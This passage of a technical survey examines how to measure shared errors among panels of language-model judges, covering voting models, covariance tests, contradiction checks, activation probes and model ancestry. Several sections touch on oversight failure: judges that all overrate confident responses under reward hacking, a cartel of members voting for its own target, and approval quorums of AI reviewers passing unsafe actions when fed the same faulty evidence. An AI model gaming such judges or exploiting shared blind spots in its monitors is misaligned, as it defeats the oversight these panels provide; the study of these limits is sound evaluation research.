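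Recording only whether each judge is right or wrong also leaves 512 combinations, but it measures dependence between the judges' errors instead of their votes. Comparing every judge with the same answer key can raise or lower the dependence. The earlier partner that is right half the time shares 0.278 bits with the first model in their votes, but 0.396 bits in their errors. This method also discards the judges' choices of wrong label, which were the main evidence of common origin in Kim and colleagues' study.

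A second approach combines small tables. A tree approximation links the nine judges through eight pairs, chosen to have the highest total mutual information, and adds up the eight values. Apart from sampling error, the sum is never more than the true total correlation, and the two are equal if each judge depends on the others only through its neighbours in the tree. Nine copies of one model meet this condition, but a panel with a common cause of error generally doesn't.

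The Gaussian formula for mutual information uses all the pairwise correlations at once and assumes a joint normal distribution. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) gives the formula as −½ ln det C nats, where det C is the determinant of the correlation matrix, the product of that matrix's eigenvalues. When correlations are weak, the result is about half the sum of the squared correlations over all pairs.

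Neuroscientists have this problem when they record many neurons, because the number of possible joint responses also multiplies. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) makes the calculation manageable by assuming that neurons respond independently once the stimulus is known. The equivalent assumption for a panel is that judges err independently once the true answer is known, which rules out shared errors.

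With unlimited data, these methods would give the following values for the dependence among errors:

| Method | XOR trio | Common-failure panel |
|---|---|---|
| True total correlation | 1 bit | 1.27 bits |
| Best tree of pairs | 0 | 0.37 bits |
| Gaussian formula | 0 | 0.92 bits |
| Independence given the true answer | 0 | 0 |

The common-success panel would get the same three estimates as the common-failure panel, because their pairs are identical. Examining triplets would reveal the dependence among the XOR trio, and nine judges form only 84 triplets, each with 27 combinations of labels. Examining triplets would still miss dependence that appears only among four or more judges.

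Another approach is to shuffle each judge's answers separately across the items, which destroys any link between judges. Recalculating the estimate on many shuffled copies of the data shows how large it tends to be when the judges are independent. If the real estimate is well above that range, the judges are almost certainly dependent. A baseline like this is essential for measures such as the one Riedl uses for triplets, which subtracts the information the best two agents give about the group's next result from the information all three give. A third agent can never reduce the true information, so chance alone tends to make the estimated difference positive.

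Many researchers, including Lee and colleagues, also subtract the shuffled average to correct the estimate. This assumes the bias is the same for dependent and independent judges. For nine identical judges with three labels, the plug-in estimate from 1,000 items is about 12.7 bits, which is correct because only three combinations of labels ever occur. The shuffled average is 4.3 bits, so subtracting it would wrongly reduce the estimate to 8.4 bits. Shuffling is therefore more reliable for detecting dependence than for measuring it.

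The result also depends on which items the votes can move between. Shuffling votes across the whole set tests whether the judges' votes are related at all. The votes of any two competent judges are related, because both tend to give the right answer. Testing for shared errors requires an answer key, because votes must be shuffled only among items with the same correct answer.

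## What can be learned from votes without an answer key

Suppose two models answer the same yes/no questions, half of which have the answer yes. Each model errs equally often whichever answer is correct, and the two agree on 82% of the questions. Two very different panels fit this description:

| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Each member right | 90% | 70% |
| Both right | 81% | 61% |
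| Both wrong | 1% | 21% |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.57 |
| Variance-based count | 2 | 1.27 |
| Both say yes | 41% | 41% |
| Both say no | 41% | 41% |
| First says yes, second says no | 9% | 9% |
| First says no, second says yes | 9% | 9% |

Without an answer key, only the last four rows are visible, and they are the same for both panels. Both members say yes when both are right about a yes or both are wrong about a no. That happens on 41% of the questions in each panel, which is half of 81% + 1% in the first and half of 61% + 21% in the second. Any formula that uses only the votes must therefore give both panels the same count, however many questions they answer.

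Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, write the relation between agreement and error as

agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are the members' error rates and e₁₂ is how often both are wrong. If the error rates are equal, this is one equation with two unknowns. An agreement of 82% fits any accuracy from 9% to 91%, with counts from 1.22 to 2.22. (Accuracy can't exceed 91%, because one member is wrong whenever they disagree.)

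Adding members still leaves more unknown error rates than agreement rates. Nine members have 511 unknown error rates, one for every group that could be wrong together, but only 502 agreement rates. The votes are consistent with any set of answers. If someone wrote down yes or no at random for each item and marked the panel against that list, the resulting errors, combined with the list, would reproduce the votes exactly.

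### The same obstacle with scores

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves a similar result for judges that give scores. It assumes that the scores share a common scale and that each is the sum of three parts: the response's quality, the judge's fixed offset for that prompt, and an error that varies between responses and averages zero across them. Any feature of the responses that also averages zero, such as how confident they sound compared with the average, can be added to the quality and subtracted from every judge's error without changing any score. The scores therefore can't show whether confident responses are better or all the judges overrate confidence. The proof doesn't require normal errors, equal variances or independence.

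Disagreement between judges measures only the errors that averaging reduces. If each judge's error is again the sum of a shared part and a separate part with variance U, the expected mean squared deviation of J judges' scores from their average is U(J − 1)/J. This expression does not include the shared part, which averaging leaves unchanged.

An outside measure of quality can reveal the errors that the judges share, but its own errors, like mistakes in an answer key, can look like shared errors too. The paper's remedy is two outside measures whose errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. The covariance between the judges' errors measured against one and their errors measured against the other is then free of this distortion.

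### Four models and the debt covenants

In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) used four models to find the numerical thresholds of financial covenants in 15,600 annual reports by US companies. Financial covenants are terms in loan agreements, such as a promise to keep debt below four times earnings. Two of the models were Gemma models from Google, one was a Qwen model from Alibaba and one was a Nemotron model from Nvidia. All four read the same selected passages and received the same instructions.

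Gun then changed one rule, to count thresholds in attached debt contracts as well as in the main report. The share of filings that each model flagged rose from about 20–22% by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, while disagreement between pairs of models changed by at most 0.3 points. In 310 filings, all four models switched from no to yes, which can't affect disagreement. Gun sampled 100 of these filings and found that 98 did state a threshold. Two common measures of agreement beyond chance, Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1, moved in opposite directions.

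The rule also mattered for research. Covenant disclosure appeared to have risen by about 13 points between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025 without the attachments, but the rise was less than eight points with them.

Two other language models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, read 420 of the filings in full. Gun used their readings to estimate that 5.2% of the filings that all four models had marked "no" did state a threshold (interval 2.5% to 9.2%). About one in eight filings with a threshold were missed by all four models. The two readers could also have missed some, so the true figures may be higher.

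These errors came mostly from the pipeline. Of the 16 missed thresholds in the main sample, five lay outside the selected passages and eight were of a kind the prompt didn't cover. Two were formulas that the program couldn't convert to numbers. All four models found the last one, but the program rejected their quotations because the sentence crossed a page break. If only ordinary covenants count, about 1% of the unanimous negatives were wrong.

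In another 56 filings, all four models found a threshold but wrongly labelled it as something other than a debt covenant. The readers found a debt covenant in every one. This is better evidence of shared misjudgement, although the prompt's wording may have encouraged the error.

### What the independence assumption provides

The votes become much more informative if one assumes that members err independently once the true answer is fixed. This assumption excludes the second panel at the start of this section. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene used it in 1979 in the method that Kohli later applied to nine judges. For yes/no items, each member has one probability of saying yes when the answer is yes, called its sensitivity, and another of saying no when the answer is no, called its specificity. As Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors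 without labeled data*, explain, the usual fitting procedure alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the members' error rates:

1. Guess each answer, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as correct and calculate each member's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each answer is yes.
4. Recalculate the rates, counting each item partly as a yes and partly as a no according to its probability. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the figures settle.

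This procedure is called expectation-maximisation (EM). No round makes the observed votes less probable under the model, but the procedure can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall, so the result can depend on the starting guess.

The result is a weighted vote. If errors don't depend on the answer, a member with accuracy a gets a weight of ln[a/(1 − a)]. A member that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2 and outvotes two members that are right 70% of the time, whose weights are 0.85 each.

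Testing the independence assumption requires more observations from the votes than the model has unknowns. For a panel of k members, the model has 2k + 1 unknowns: two rates for each member and the share of items whose answer is yes. The frequencies of the 2^k possible vote patterns add up to 1, so they provide 2^k − 1 observations.

| Members | Unknowns | Observations | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
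| 2 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| 9 | 19 | 511 | 492 |

Three members are enough to estimate accuracy but leave nothing over for a test. With independent errors, the agreement equation becomes 2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂), where a₁₂ is the agreement between members 1 and 2. Combining the equations for all three pairs gives

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1)/(2a₂₃ − 1).

If every pair agrees 82% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.64 and the error rate is either 10% or 90%. If we assume the members are better than chance, it is 10%. But three members that are each right 70% of the time, with errors correlated at 0.57, can produce exactly the same votes, and the formula would wrongly estimate their accuracy at 90%. A few voting patterns are incompatible with independence. For example, if every pair disagrees more often than it agrees, the right-hand side is negative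 and no error rate fits.

A set of four AI models leaves six degrees of freedom for testing the Dawid–Skene model. Gun fitted it to the four models' votes and measured the misfit with a statistic called G². If the Dawid–Skene model were correct, G² would be about 6 and would exceed 12.6 only 5% of the time. It was 444 without the attachments and 467 with them, and every pair of AI models voted yes together more often than the fitted model predicted.

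The test therefore clearly rejected independence, but the fitted model's estimates did not reveal a problem. They put each AI model's sensitivity between 0.87 and 0.93. They also implied that a filing all four AI models marked "no" had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of stating a threshold, while Gun estimated 5% from full readings. When Gun included the attachments, the fitted share of filings with a threshold rose from about 22% to 25%, although the filings had not changed.

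Platanios and colleagues also offer a method for dependent errors. It selects the error rates that match the observed agreement while making the errors as independent as possible. On two real datasets, its accuracy estimates were within a few percentage points of the truth. In one, some classifiers sorted noun phrases by spelling and others by the surrounding words, so they could reasonably be expected to make different mistakes. However, the method is unsuitable for measuring an effective number because it always selects the explanation with the least dependence, which would be the first of the two panels above.

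### Finding relatives from covariances

Independence also leaves a pattern in the covariances between votes. Write a yes vote as 1 and a no vote as 0. Member i's average vote is its sensitivity when the answer is yes and one minus its specificity when the answer is no. The difference between these averages, which we can call dᵢ, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. If two members are independent given the answer, their votes move together only because both respond to it. If a share p of the answers are yes, the covariance of their votes is therefore

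p(1 − p)dᵢdⱼ.

The covariance between any two members is the product of two numbers, one for each member, times a common factor. Mathematicians call a table with this structure "rank one". Parisi and colleagues estimate the members' numbers from the table's leading eigenvector and use them to rank the members. As before, the votes don't determine the overall sign, so the method needs an assumption, such as that most members are better than chance.

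For any four members, this pattern means cov₁₂ × cov₃₄ should equal cov₁₃ × cov₂₄. Suppose four members are each right 80% of the time on balanced items, with independent errors. Every covariance is then 0.09, and both products are 0.0081. If member 2 instead copies member 1, cov₁₂ rises to 0.25 and the first product rises to 0.0225, so it no longer matches the second and the copying can be detected without an answer key.

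Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, add up such mismatches for each pair and group members whose totals are high. They assume that each group follows a hidden source and that the sources are independent given the true answer. They applied the method to 124 programs from a contest to find cancer mutations and checked the results against the answer key. High totals reliably indicated dependent errors. On three datasets from the contest, taking the groups into account lowered the error rate from 1.7% to 1.6%, from 2.8% to 2.3% and from 2.3% to 1.8%, with false positives and false negatives weighted equally.

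The version of the algorithm for exact covariances puts members that are all independent given the true answer into one group, whose hidden source is the answer itself. The number of groups is therefore not an effective number of independent judgements.

Tests of pairs also miss dependence that is spread evenly across the pairs. In the earlier common-failure panel, all nine members are wrong together on 10% of items, so every pair has the same covariance and all the products match. Larger groups of votes do reveal a problem, because this panel is unanimous on 19% of items, while nine independent members with the same pairwise agreement would be unanimous on 15%.

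Even so, the extra unanimity doesn't determine the count. The votes would be the same if all nine members were right on that 10% of items instead of wrong. The members would then be 80% accurate with a variance-based count of 7.4, instead of 70% accurate with a count of 2.9.

### When every member follows the same wrong standard

The second panel at the start of this section could have arisen because both members judge whether a claim sounds plausible instead of whether it is true. Suppose these two standards give the same answer on 75% of items. Each member applies the plausibility standard correctly 90% of the time, and the members' mistakes in applying it are independent. Each member is then right about the truth on 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of items, and the two members' errors about the truth correlate at 0.57.

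Nine such members would pass every test of independence, because their votes are independent given what sounds plausible. The Dawid–Skene model would fit perfectly and estimate their accuracy at 90%. Its pooled verdicts would match what sounds plausible on 99.9% of items and be correct on 75%. The fit would imply nine independent judgements, but the true variance-based count is 1.6.

Jaffe and colleagues note that an independent panel and a panel with a single hidden source are the same model if the source is the true answer. We can't tell from the votes whether it is. More data make the estimate of the source more precise without bringing the source any closer to the truth.

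Adding one member that follows the truth doesn't help either. Suppose three members follow the plausibility standard as above, and a fourth is correct 90% of the time, with independent errors.

| | Real accuracy | Accuracy estimated from votes |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three | 70% | 90% |
| The fourth member | 90% | 70% |

The fourth member agrees with the plausibility standard on only 70% of items, so its estimated reliability is the lowest. The covariance test passes here too, as it does in Jaffe and colleagues' model whenever at least three of the four members share a source. If two members followed the truth, the test would fail, and the votes would reveal that there were two standards but not which one was right.

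Parisi and colleagues studied a similar situation, in which a cartel of members votes for its own target instead of the truth. This adds a second component to the covariance table. If the cartel's target is unrelated to the truth and the honest members form the stronger component, their method ignores the cartel when there are enough items. In simulations, the method failed once the cartel was too large. If a panel's language models all learned from the same text, they could all belong to a cartel, leaving the panel with no honest members.

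### Learning reliability from agreement

Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, tested a simplified Dawid–Skene model on nine small language models. It gives each model one reliability and assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options. The models answered 1,440 four-option questions and 120 arithmetic problems, with eight samples per question. Rozza and colleagues fitted the reliabilities on half of the questions without using the answers, then tested the pooled verdicts on the other half. These are averages over ten such splits:

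| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, one answer per model | 63.0% |
| Equal weights, all samples | 71.4% |
| Reliabilities learned from agreement, all samples | 76.9% |
| Reliabilities measured with an answer key, all samples | 76.2% |
| Best single model | 75.0% |

Weights based on agreement alone were about as good as weights based on an answer key. The small difference between the two is within the uncertainty when that uncertainty includes the variation from refitting the models on new samples. Most of the gain over the best single model came from the arithmetic problems.

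Even without an answer key, the votes provably determine every model's reliability under the following conditions. There must be at least three options, fixed in advance, and at least three models must do better or worse than random guessing. Each model must be equally reliable on every question, spread its errors evenly over the wrong options, and err independently of the others given the correct answer.

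The proof compares how often pairs of models agree with how often triplets do. Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time on questions with four options. Any two agree on 52% of questions, and all three agree on 34.6%. After correction for chance, the pairwise figure is 0.52 − 0.25 = 0.27, and the triplet figure is 0.346 − 3 × 0.52/4 + 2/16 = 0.081. Dividing the triplet figure by the pairwise figure and multiplying by K/(K − 2), where K is the number of options, gives (0.081/0.27) × 2 = 0.6. This is the third model's reliability on a scale where guessing is 0 and perfection is 1, and it converts back to 70% accuracy.

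With two options, the formula would divide by zero, because swapping right and wrong leaves yes/no votes unchanged. With three or more, the formula assumes that right answers agree while wrong ones scatter, so it doesn't need to assume that the models do better than chance. But a single tempting wrong option breaks that assumption. If every model follows the same wrong standard and otherwise scatters its answers, the theorem guarantees only that the votes determine how reliably each model follows that standard.

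Rozza and colleagues used the answer key to check whether the models' errors were dependent. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 43% of the time, roughly 11 points more often than expected under independence. The excess was no larger for models that shared a pre-training lineage. The researchers then extended their statistical model so that each question could have a lure, a wrong answer that attracts several models at once. With one answer per model, the extension changed almost nothing. With all the samples, the fitted statistical models did respond to the lure, but their verdicts were less accurate than those of the original, which ignored dependence. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points when lures acted within lineages and by 0.4 when they acted on the whole panel.

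Its stated confidence was much less accurate. On average, it gave its chosen answer a probability of 99.1% but was right only 76.9% of the time. Part of this overconfidence comes from counting a model's eight samples as eight separate pieces of evidence. Counting them as one lowered the average probability to 91.7%, which is still far too high.

A good fit to the votes didn't guarantee good verdicts. With one answer per model, every split had a second solution that made the votes more probable than the one EM found from its usual starting point. That solution treated the strongest models as very unreliable and counted their votes against the answers they gave. Its verdicts were right only about 9% of the time.

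### Ising models of dependent judges

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, build dependence into the model directly. An Ising model, originally a description of magnets, gives each pair of judges a coupling. With J as 1 for a yes vote and 0 for a no, the probability of a set of votes, given the true answer, is proportional to

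exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ),

where the second sum covers each pair once. The number hⱼ sets judge j's tendency to say yes. A positive Wⱼₖ makes judges j and k more likely to say yes together than their separate tendencies would. If every W is zero, the judges are independent given the answer. If the couplings are the same for both answers, they cancel out when one compares yes with no, and the best verdict is still a weighted vote. If the couplings differ, the best verdict also gives weight to pairs of votes.

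The paper proves that the last case can matter a great deal. For example, a large panel might split about evenly whenever the correct answer is no. When the correct answer is yes, most of the judges agree, but they are equally likely to agree on yes or on no. Each judge is right only half the time, so a vote weighted by individual accuracy does no better than chance. A rule that answers yes whenever the vote is lopsided becomes almost perfect as the panel grows. The paper also proves that a similar gap exists for judges that are each better than chance.

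The extra flexibility uses up observations. With separate couplings for each answer, five judges have 31 unknowns and 31 observations, so a test needs at least six. The ten judges in the main experiment have 111 unknowns and 1,023 observations. Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted the models by EM without labels and used human labels or known errors to measure accuracy:

| Task | Couplings differ by answer | Same couplings | Weighted vote, no couplings | Majority vote |
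|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 91.2% | 89.9% | 82.0% | 80.4% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 79.2% | 78.0% | 69.4% | 69.5% |
| Correctness of a summary | 80.1% | 80.6% | 73.7% | 56.1% |

These large gains contrast with the lure experiment and with an earlier model with pairwise interactions. Jaffe and colleagues note that the earlier model's own developers found it did not improve predictions. Balasubramanian and colleagues have not proved that their fitting procedure finds the correct couplings. Couplings also would not show that a panel follows one wrong standard, because setting them all to zero already reproduces that panel's votes exactly.

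### Good verdicts and measured dependence

More accurate verdicts don't show that a method has measured dependence correctly. Suppose nine judges are equally accurate and every pair has the same error correlation. A method that treats them alike will usually return the majority verdict, whether the correlation is 0 and the effective number of judges is nine, or the correlation is 0.57 and the effective number is 1.6. Choosing an answer requires only identifying the more probable one, but the effective number depends on how often the judges are wrong together. Rozza and colleagues' model, for example, chose answers well while assuming no dependence.

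Couplings can also improve verdicts for reasons unrelated to shared flaws. If some items are harder than others, the judges' votes will be dependent given the answer, and a model with couplings can use that pattern. The correlation between two judges' errors also depends on their links to all the other judges, so even a correct coupling isn't an error correlation.

Researchers can check the estimated dependence directly by comparing it with the dependence measured against an answer key on the same items, as Jaffe and colleagues did for the mutation-finding programs. A method that passes this check on one task could still fail on another where the judges share a standard that the first task didn't reveal.

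## Evidence beyond the votes: contradictions, internals, ancestry and experiments

A panel's votes on unrelated claims are consistent with any pattern of right and wrong answers, so two very different panels could agree on the same 82% of questions. If two claims contradict each other, some of those patterns are impossible, even when nobody knows which claim is true. Researchers have also looked for evidence of shared errors in the models' internal states, ancestry, and experiments that give several members the same bad information.

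### Claims that can't both be true

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana study pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. When both models accept the same false claim, they call it false agreement. Its rate depends on how often each model accepts false claims, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation ρ between their errors on those claims:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

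The product p₁p₂ is the rate that independent errors would give, and the rest comes from correlation. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.3, the product is 4% and correlation adds 4.8%, so both models accept the same 8.8% of false claims.

This formula requires an answer key. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana find a lower bound on the rate of false agreement without one by pairing each claim with an opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, one claim might be that 61 is smaller than 72 and the other that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both, they share an error, whichever claim is false. The share of pairs on which this happens is the lower bound, called the consistency floor.

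In the paper's example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of the 10, both also accept the true claim. The rate of false agreement is therefore 10%, of which the floor certifies 6%. Invented figures for the other 90 pairs show how much remains unknown:

| Claims that both models accept | Pairs | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims | 6 | 6 |
| Only the false claim | 4 | 4 |
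| Only the true claim | 76 | 0 |
| Neither claim | 14 | 0 |

Without an answer key, the two middle rows merge into 80 pairs in which the models jointly accept one claim, which may be true or false. The votes are therefore compatible with any rate of false agreement from 6% to 86%. The votes alone can't narrow this range, because either claim in each of the 80 pairs could be the true one, whatever is true in the others. More pairs without answers would let us estimate the two limits more precisely but wouldn't bring them closer together.

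The check detects no errors in a model that never contradicts itself, because accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one is as consistent as getting both right. Training a model to treat opposite claims consistently can therefore lower the floor to zero without removing any shared errors.

A positive floor doesn't establish that errors are dependent, either. Two models with independent errors that each accept 24.5% of false claims would both accept 6% of them. Comparing how often the models contradict themselves separately and together can provide evidence of dependence. If each model accepts both claims in 10% of pairs, independent contradictions would coincide in 1% of pairs, so an observed 6% would be strong evidence of dependence. The correlation between their contradictions would then be 0.56, but the correlation between their consistent errors would still be unknown.

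Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J families. The five datasets covered short factual statements, popular misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one text follows from another, and the sentiment of film reviews. This gave 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset. They calculated the floor on every dataset except the one on misconceptions, whose answers don't form suitable pairs.

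With the models' ordinary answers, the floor certified 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from a bias towards yes, since a model that accepts nearly every claim will often accept two opposite ones. After the researchers adjusted the models' thresholds to reduce this bias, the floor certified 30% to 78%. Excluding the short factual statements, where shared errors were rare, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair jointly accepted after the adjustment were false, but the floor could certify only 2% to 11%.

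Anyone using this check on new material must also write the opposite claims, and the guarantee fails if both claims in a pair can be true. For example, "the report blames the pilot" and "the report blames the airline" may both be true, and then two models that accept both have made no mistake.

### Reading the models' internals

A model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, might contain information about a claim that doesn't appear in its answer. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and classifies the claim as true if the sum passes a threshold. Two models could give the same wrong answer while probes on their activations classify the claim differently, in which case the probes' judgements might be more independent than the answers.

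Gorbett and colleagues added a question to each claim asking whether it was true, followed by "Yes" in one copy and "No" in another. They recorded the activations at that last word and used labelled claims to find the weights. Their simpler probe, called mass-mean, takes its weights from the difference between the average activations for true claims and for false ones. They then compared the probes with the models' own answers, adjusted so that each model said yes as often as its probe did:

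| | Models' answers | Mass-mean probes |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement expected from error rates alone | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| False agreement added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Total false agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Error correlation | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Variance-based count for two members | 1.60 | 1.56 |

(The last row applies the standard formula to the average correlations, which cover false claims only.)

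The probes shared fewer errors because they made fewer errors, not because their errors were more independent. A second type of probe, based on logistic regression, gave the same result, reducing false agreement from 14.5% to 8.8% while the error correlation rose by 0.12. Training both models' probes on the same claims explains part of that rise, since training them on separate claims lowered the correlation by 0.04.

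The accuracy comparison favours the probes, because they learned from labelled claims and the models answered without that training. The gain was also uneven, as mass-mean probes cut false agreement on popular misconceptions from 21.0% to 10.2% but did slightly worse than the models' answers on questions about a passage.

These results give little reason to seek access to the models' internals when estimating an effective number. The probes were no more independent than the answers, and anyone with enough labelled claims to train a probe could use those claims to measure the error correlation of the answers directly. Contrast-consistent search, which trains probes without labels, did little better than chance on models that had not been trained to follow instructions. More sophisticated ways of reading the internals might do better, since the main tests used only linear probes on the last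 layer.

Internals were more useful for finding individual mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank the claims that both probes accepted by how likely they were to be false. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random false claim above a random true one, so guessing would score 0.5. With mass-mean probes, the detector scored 0.82 when trained on claims from the same dataset and 0.64 when trained on claims from the other four. It did worse than guessing in 67 of 428 transfer tests. On the dataset of short factual statements, reviewing the top tenth of its list would catch 78% of the shared errors if the detector had been trained on that dataset, but only 38% if it had not.

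The detector scored slightly higher with activations from the better single model than with activations from both, so there was no sign of a pattern that appears only when two models are wrong together. Ranking claims by how close the less certain probe was to its threshold also worked, without training a detector. It scored 0.71 with mass-mean probes and 0.77 with logistic ones. But models are sometimes confident when they share an error. On the science questions in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, gpt-4.1 and the Claude models had average confidence scores of about 0.85 and 0.78 when they gave the same wrong answer. There were only 12 such cases, but a search for low certainty would probably miss errors like these.

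### Family as a guide to shared errors

A model's developer is usually public, so choosing members from different families is the easiest way to try to make a panel more independent. Three studies have compared error correlations within and between families. The last two columns of the table below show what each average correlation would mean for a panel of nine equally correlated members.

| Study | Same family | Different families | Count for nine, same | Count for nine, different |
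|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 0.44 | 0.39 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

All three found lower correlations between families, but in each case the nine members would still count as fewer than three.

Kohli's panel had only two same-family pairs, one from OpenAI with an error correlation of 0.437 and one from Meta with 0.435. The other pairs averaged 0.389. The three most correlated pairs all crossed families (Claude and Gemini at 0.603, GPT-4o and Claude at 0.588, and Mistral and DeepSeek at 0.564), as did the least correlated pair, Gemini and Llama 4 Scout at 0.161. Knowing that two judges came from different developers was therefore very little help in predicting how much their errors overlapped. The most accurate judges tended to fail on the same hard items. When Kohli kept only the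 most accurate judge from each family, the seven remaining judges provided the equivalent of 1.93 independent judgements, lower than the average of 2.09 for all possible panels of seven.

The gap is larger in *SynthAVE* because its 21 judges were seven models, each run with three different prompts, so "same family" there means the same model. The 21 pairs that shared a model had an average correlation of 0.53, and the other 189 pairs had an average of 0.34. The average over all pairs was 0.36, which gives the count of about 2.6 reported earlier. Seven models with one prompt each, correlated at the cross-family average, would give a count of 2.3, so the other 14 judges added only about 0.3.

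Changing the model also clearly improved accuracy more than changing the prompt. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, while one model with three prompts was right 89.9% of the time. The correlations are probably somewhat too low, because 86% of the reference labels came from a text-generating program and entered the dataset without human review when the panel's majority agreed with them. Any mistake shared by the program and the majority therefore counted as a correct answer.

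In Gorbett and colleagues' study, the lower correlation between families made almost no difference to false agreement, which was 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them with mass-mean probes, and 8.4% and 8.9% with logistic probes. One reason is that two of the five families had only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average. Among the other three families, the correlation with mass-mean probes was 0.36 within families and 0.30 between them. When the researchers also compared only models of similar size, they could no longer distinguish this difference from chance. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%.

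Choosing the pair with the lowest correlation can also backfire, because weak models tend to make less correlated errors. On the short factual statements, the least correlated pair had a false agreement rate of 4.9%, compared with 0.6% for the best pair.

Ancestry is a better guide when models are nearly identical. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, errors correlated at 0.73 to 0.91 between two estimates from the same model, and at 0.37 to 0.60 between estimates from different models. But a model's family name doesn't always show which models it most resembles. *TokenPrint* (2026), a method for tracing a model's origins, found that distillation had made a Llama-based model more like its teacher, although the two shared no weights.

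Even a different kind of judge may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two commercial "decision models" at marking work against a list of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors made by Jev, one of the decision models. Shared training could explain this, but so could unwritten marking conventions that the human markers followed.

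### Comparing how models write

Tieman and Markou look for relatedness in the text that models produce on unrelated tasks. They collected repeated responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' responses together rather than separately. Suppose two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If they compress to 600 bytes together, the distance between them is (600 − 400)/500 = 0.4. If they compress to 800, the distance is 0.8, because the responses share fewer patterns that the program can use.

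Long responses or an unusual mix of characters can also change this distance. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes in every response, recalculated the distances, and removed the part of the original distances that the new ones predicted. The remainder depends mainly on the order and structure of the writing.

Models whose writing differed more were less likely to choose the same wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. The average rank correlation was −0.22, after adjusting for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning. Two other measures of meaning gave correlations of −0.13 and −0.11. Correlations this small leave most of the variation in shared errors unexplained.

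Diversity of writing still helped in choosing better panels. For each benchmark, Tieman and Markou took the 200 five-model panels with the most diverse writing. By majority vote, these panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other panels of similar ability. They also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. Choosing the panels required no answers to the benchmark questions, so the method can help someone without an answer key pick a better panel, but it can't convert a difference in writing into a number of independent judgements.

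### Giving several members the same bad evidence

Models that otherwise have nothing in common will still fail together if they all rely on the same faulty source. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, consider panels that must approve an action before a computer system carries it out. They measure safety by the smallest number of faults that could reach enough members to approve a bad action. If three of five members must approve and one outdated measurement reaches three of them, that number is 1. Adding members while still requiring three approvals can't raise the number, because the same three members could still approve the action.

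This number describes the worst case. It isn't an effective number, because an effective number also depends on how often faults occur. Calculating the worst-case number requires knowing where the evidence comes from. For example, two monitoring services can look like separate sources when both read from the same database.

He and Yu simulated panels of three in which two approvals were enough. In each test, a fault made an unsafe action look safe:

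| Reviewers | Evidence | Unsafe actions approved | Reviewers disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Shared | 97.3% | 25.8% |
| Different models | Shared | 96.8% | 26.1% |
| One model | Separate | 6.7% | 90.8% |
| Different models | Separate | 6.7% | 91.7% |

The reviewers in this simulation were random draws, not language models, and the program set each one's probability of approving an unsafe action after receiving faulty evidence. At 94%, one of the values used, at least two of three reviewers approve with probability 0.94³ + 3 × 0.94² × 0.06 = 99.0%. With seven reviewers and four approvals needed, the probability rises to 99.96%. As in Condorcet's theorem, adding voters who are usually wrong makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

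A programmed simulation can confirm that code matches a formula and show what follows from a set of assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold for real models. The simulation left out the possibility that different models might detect different warning signs in the same faulty evidence. It also assumed that copies of one model would make independent mistakes when reading separate sources, which is doubtful because errors correlate strongly between samples from the same model. He and Yu state that their figures exclude faults shared by a whole model family.

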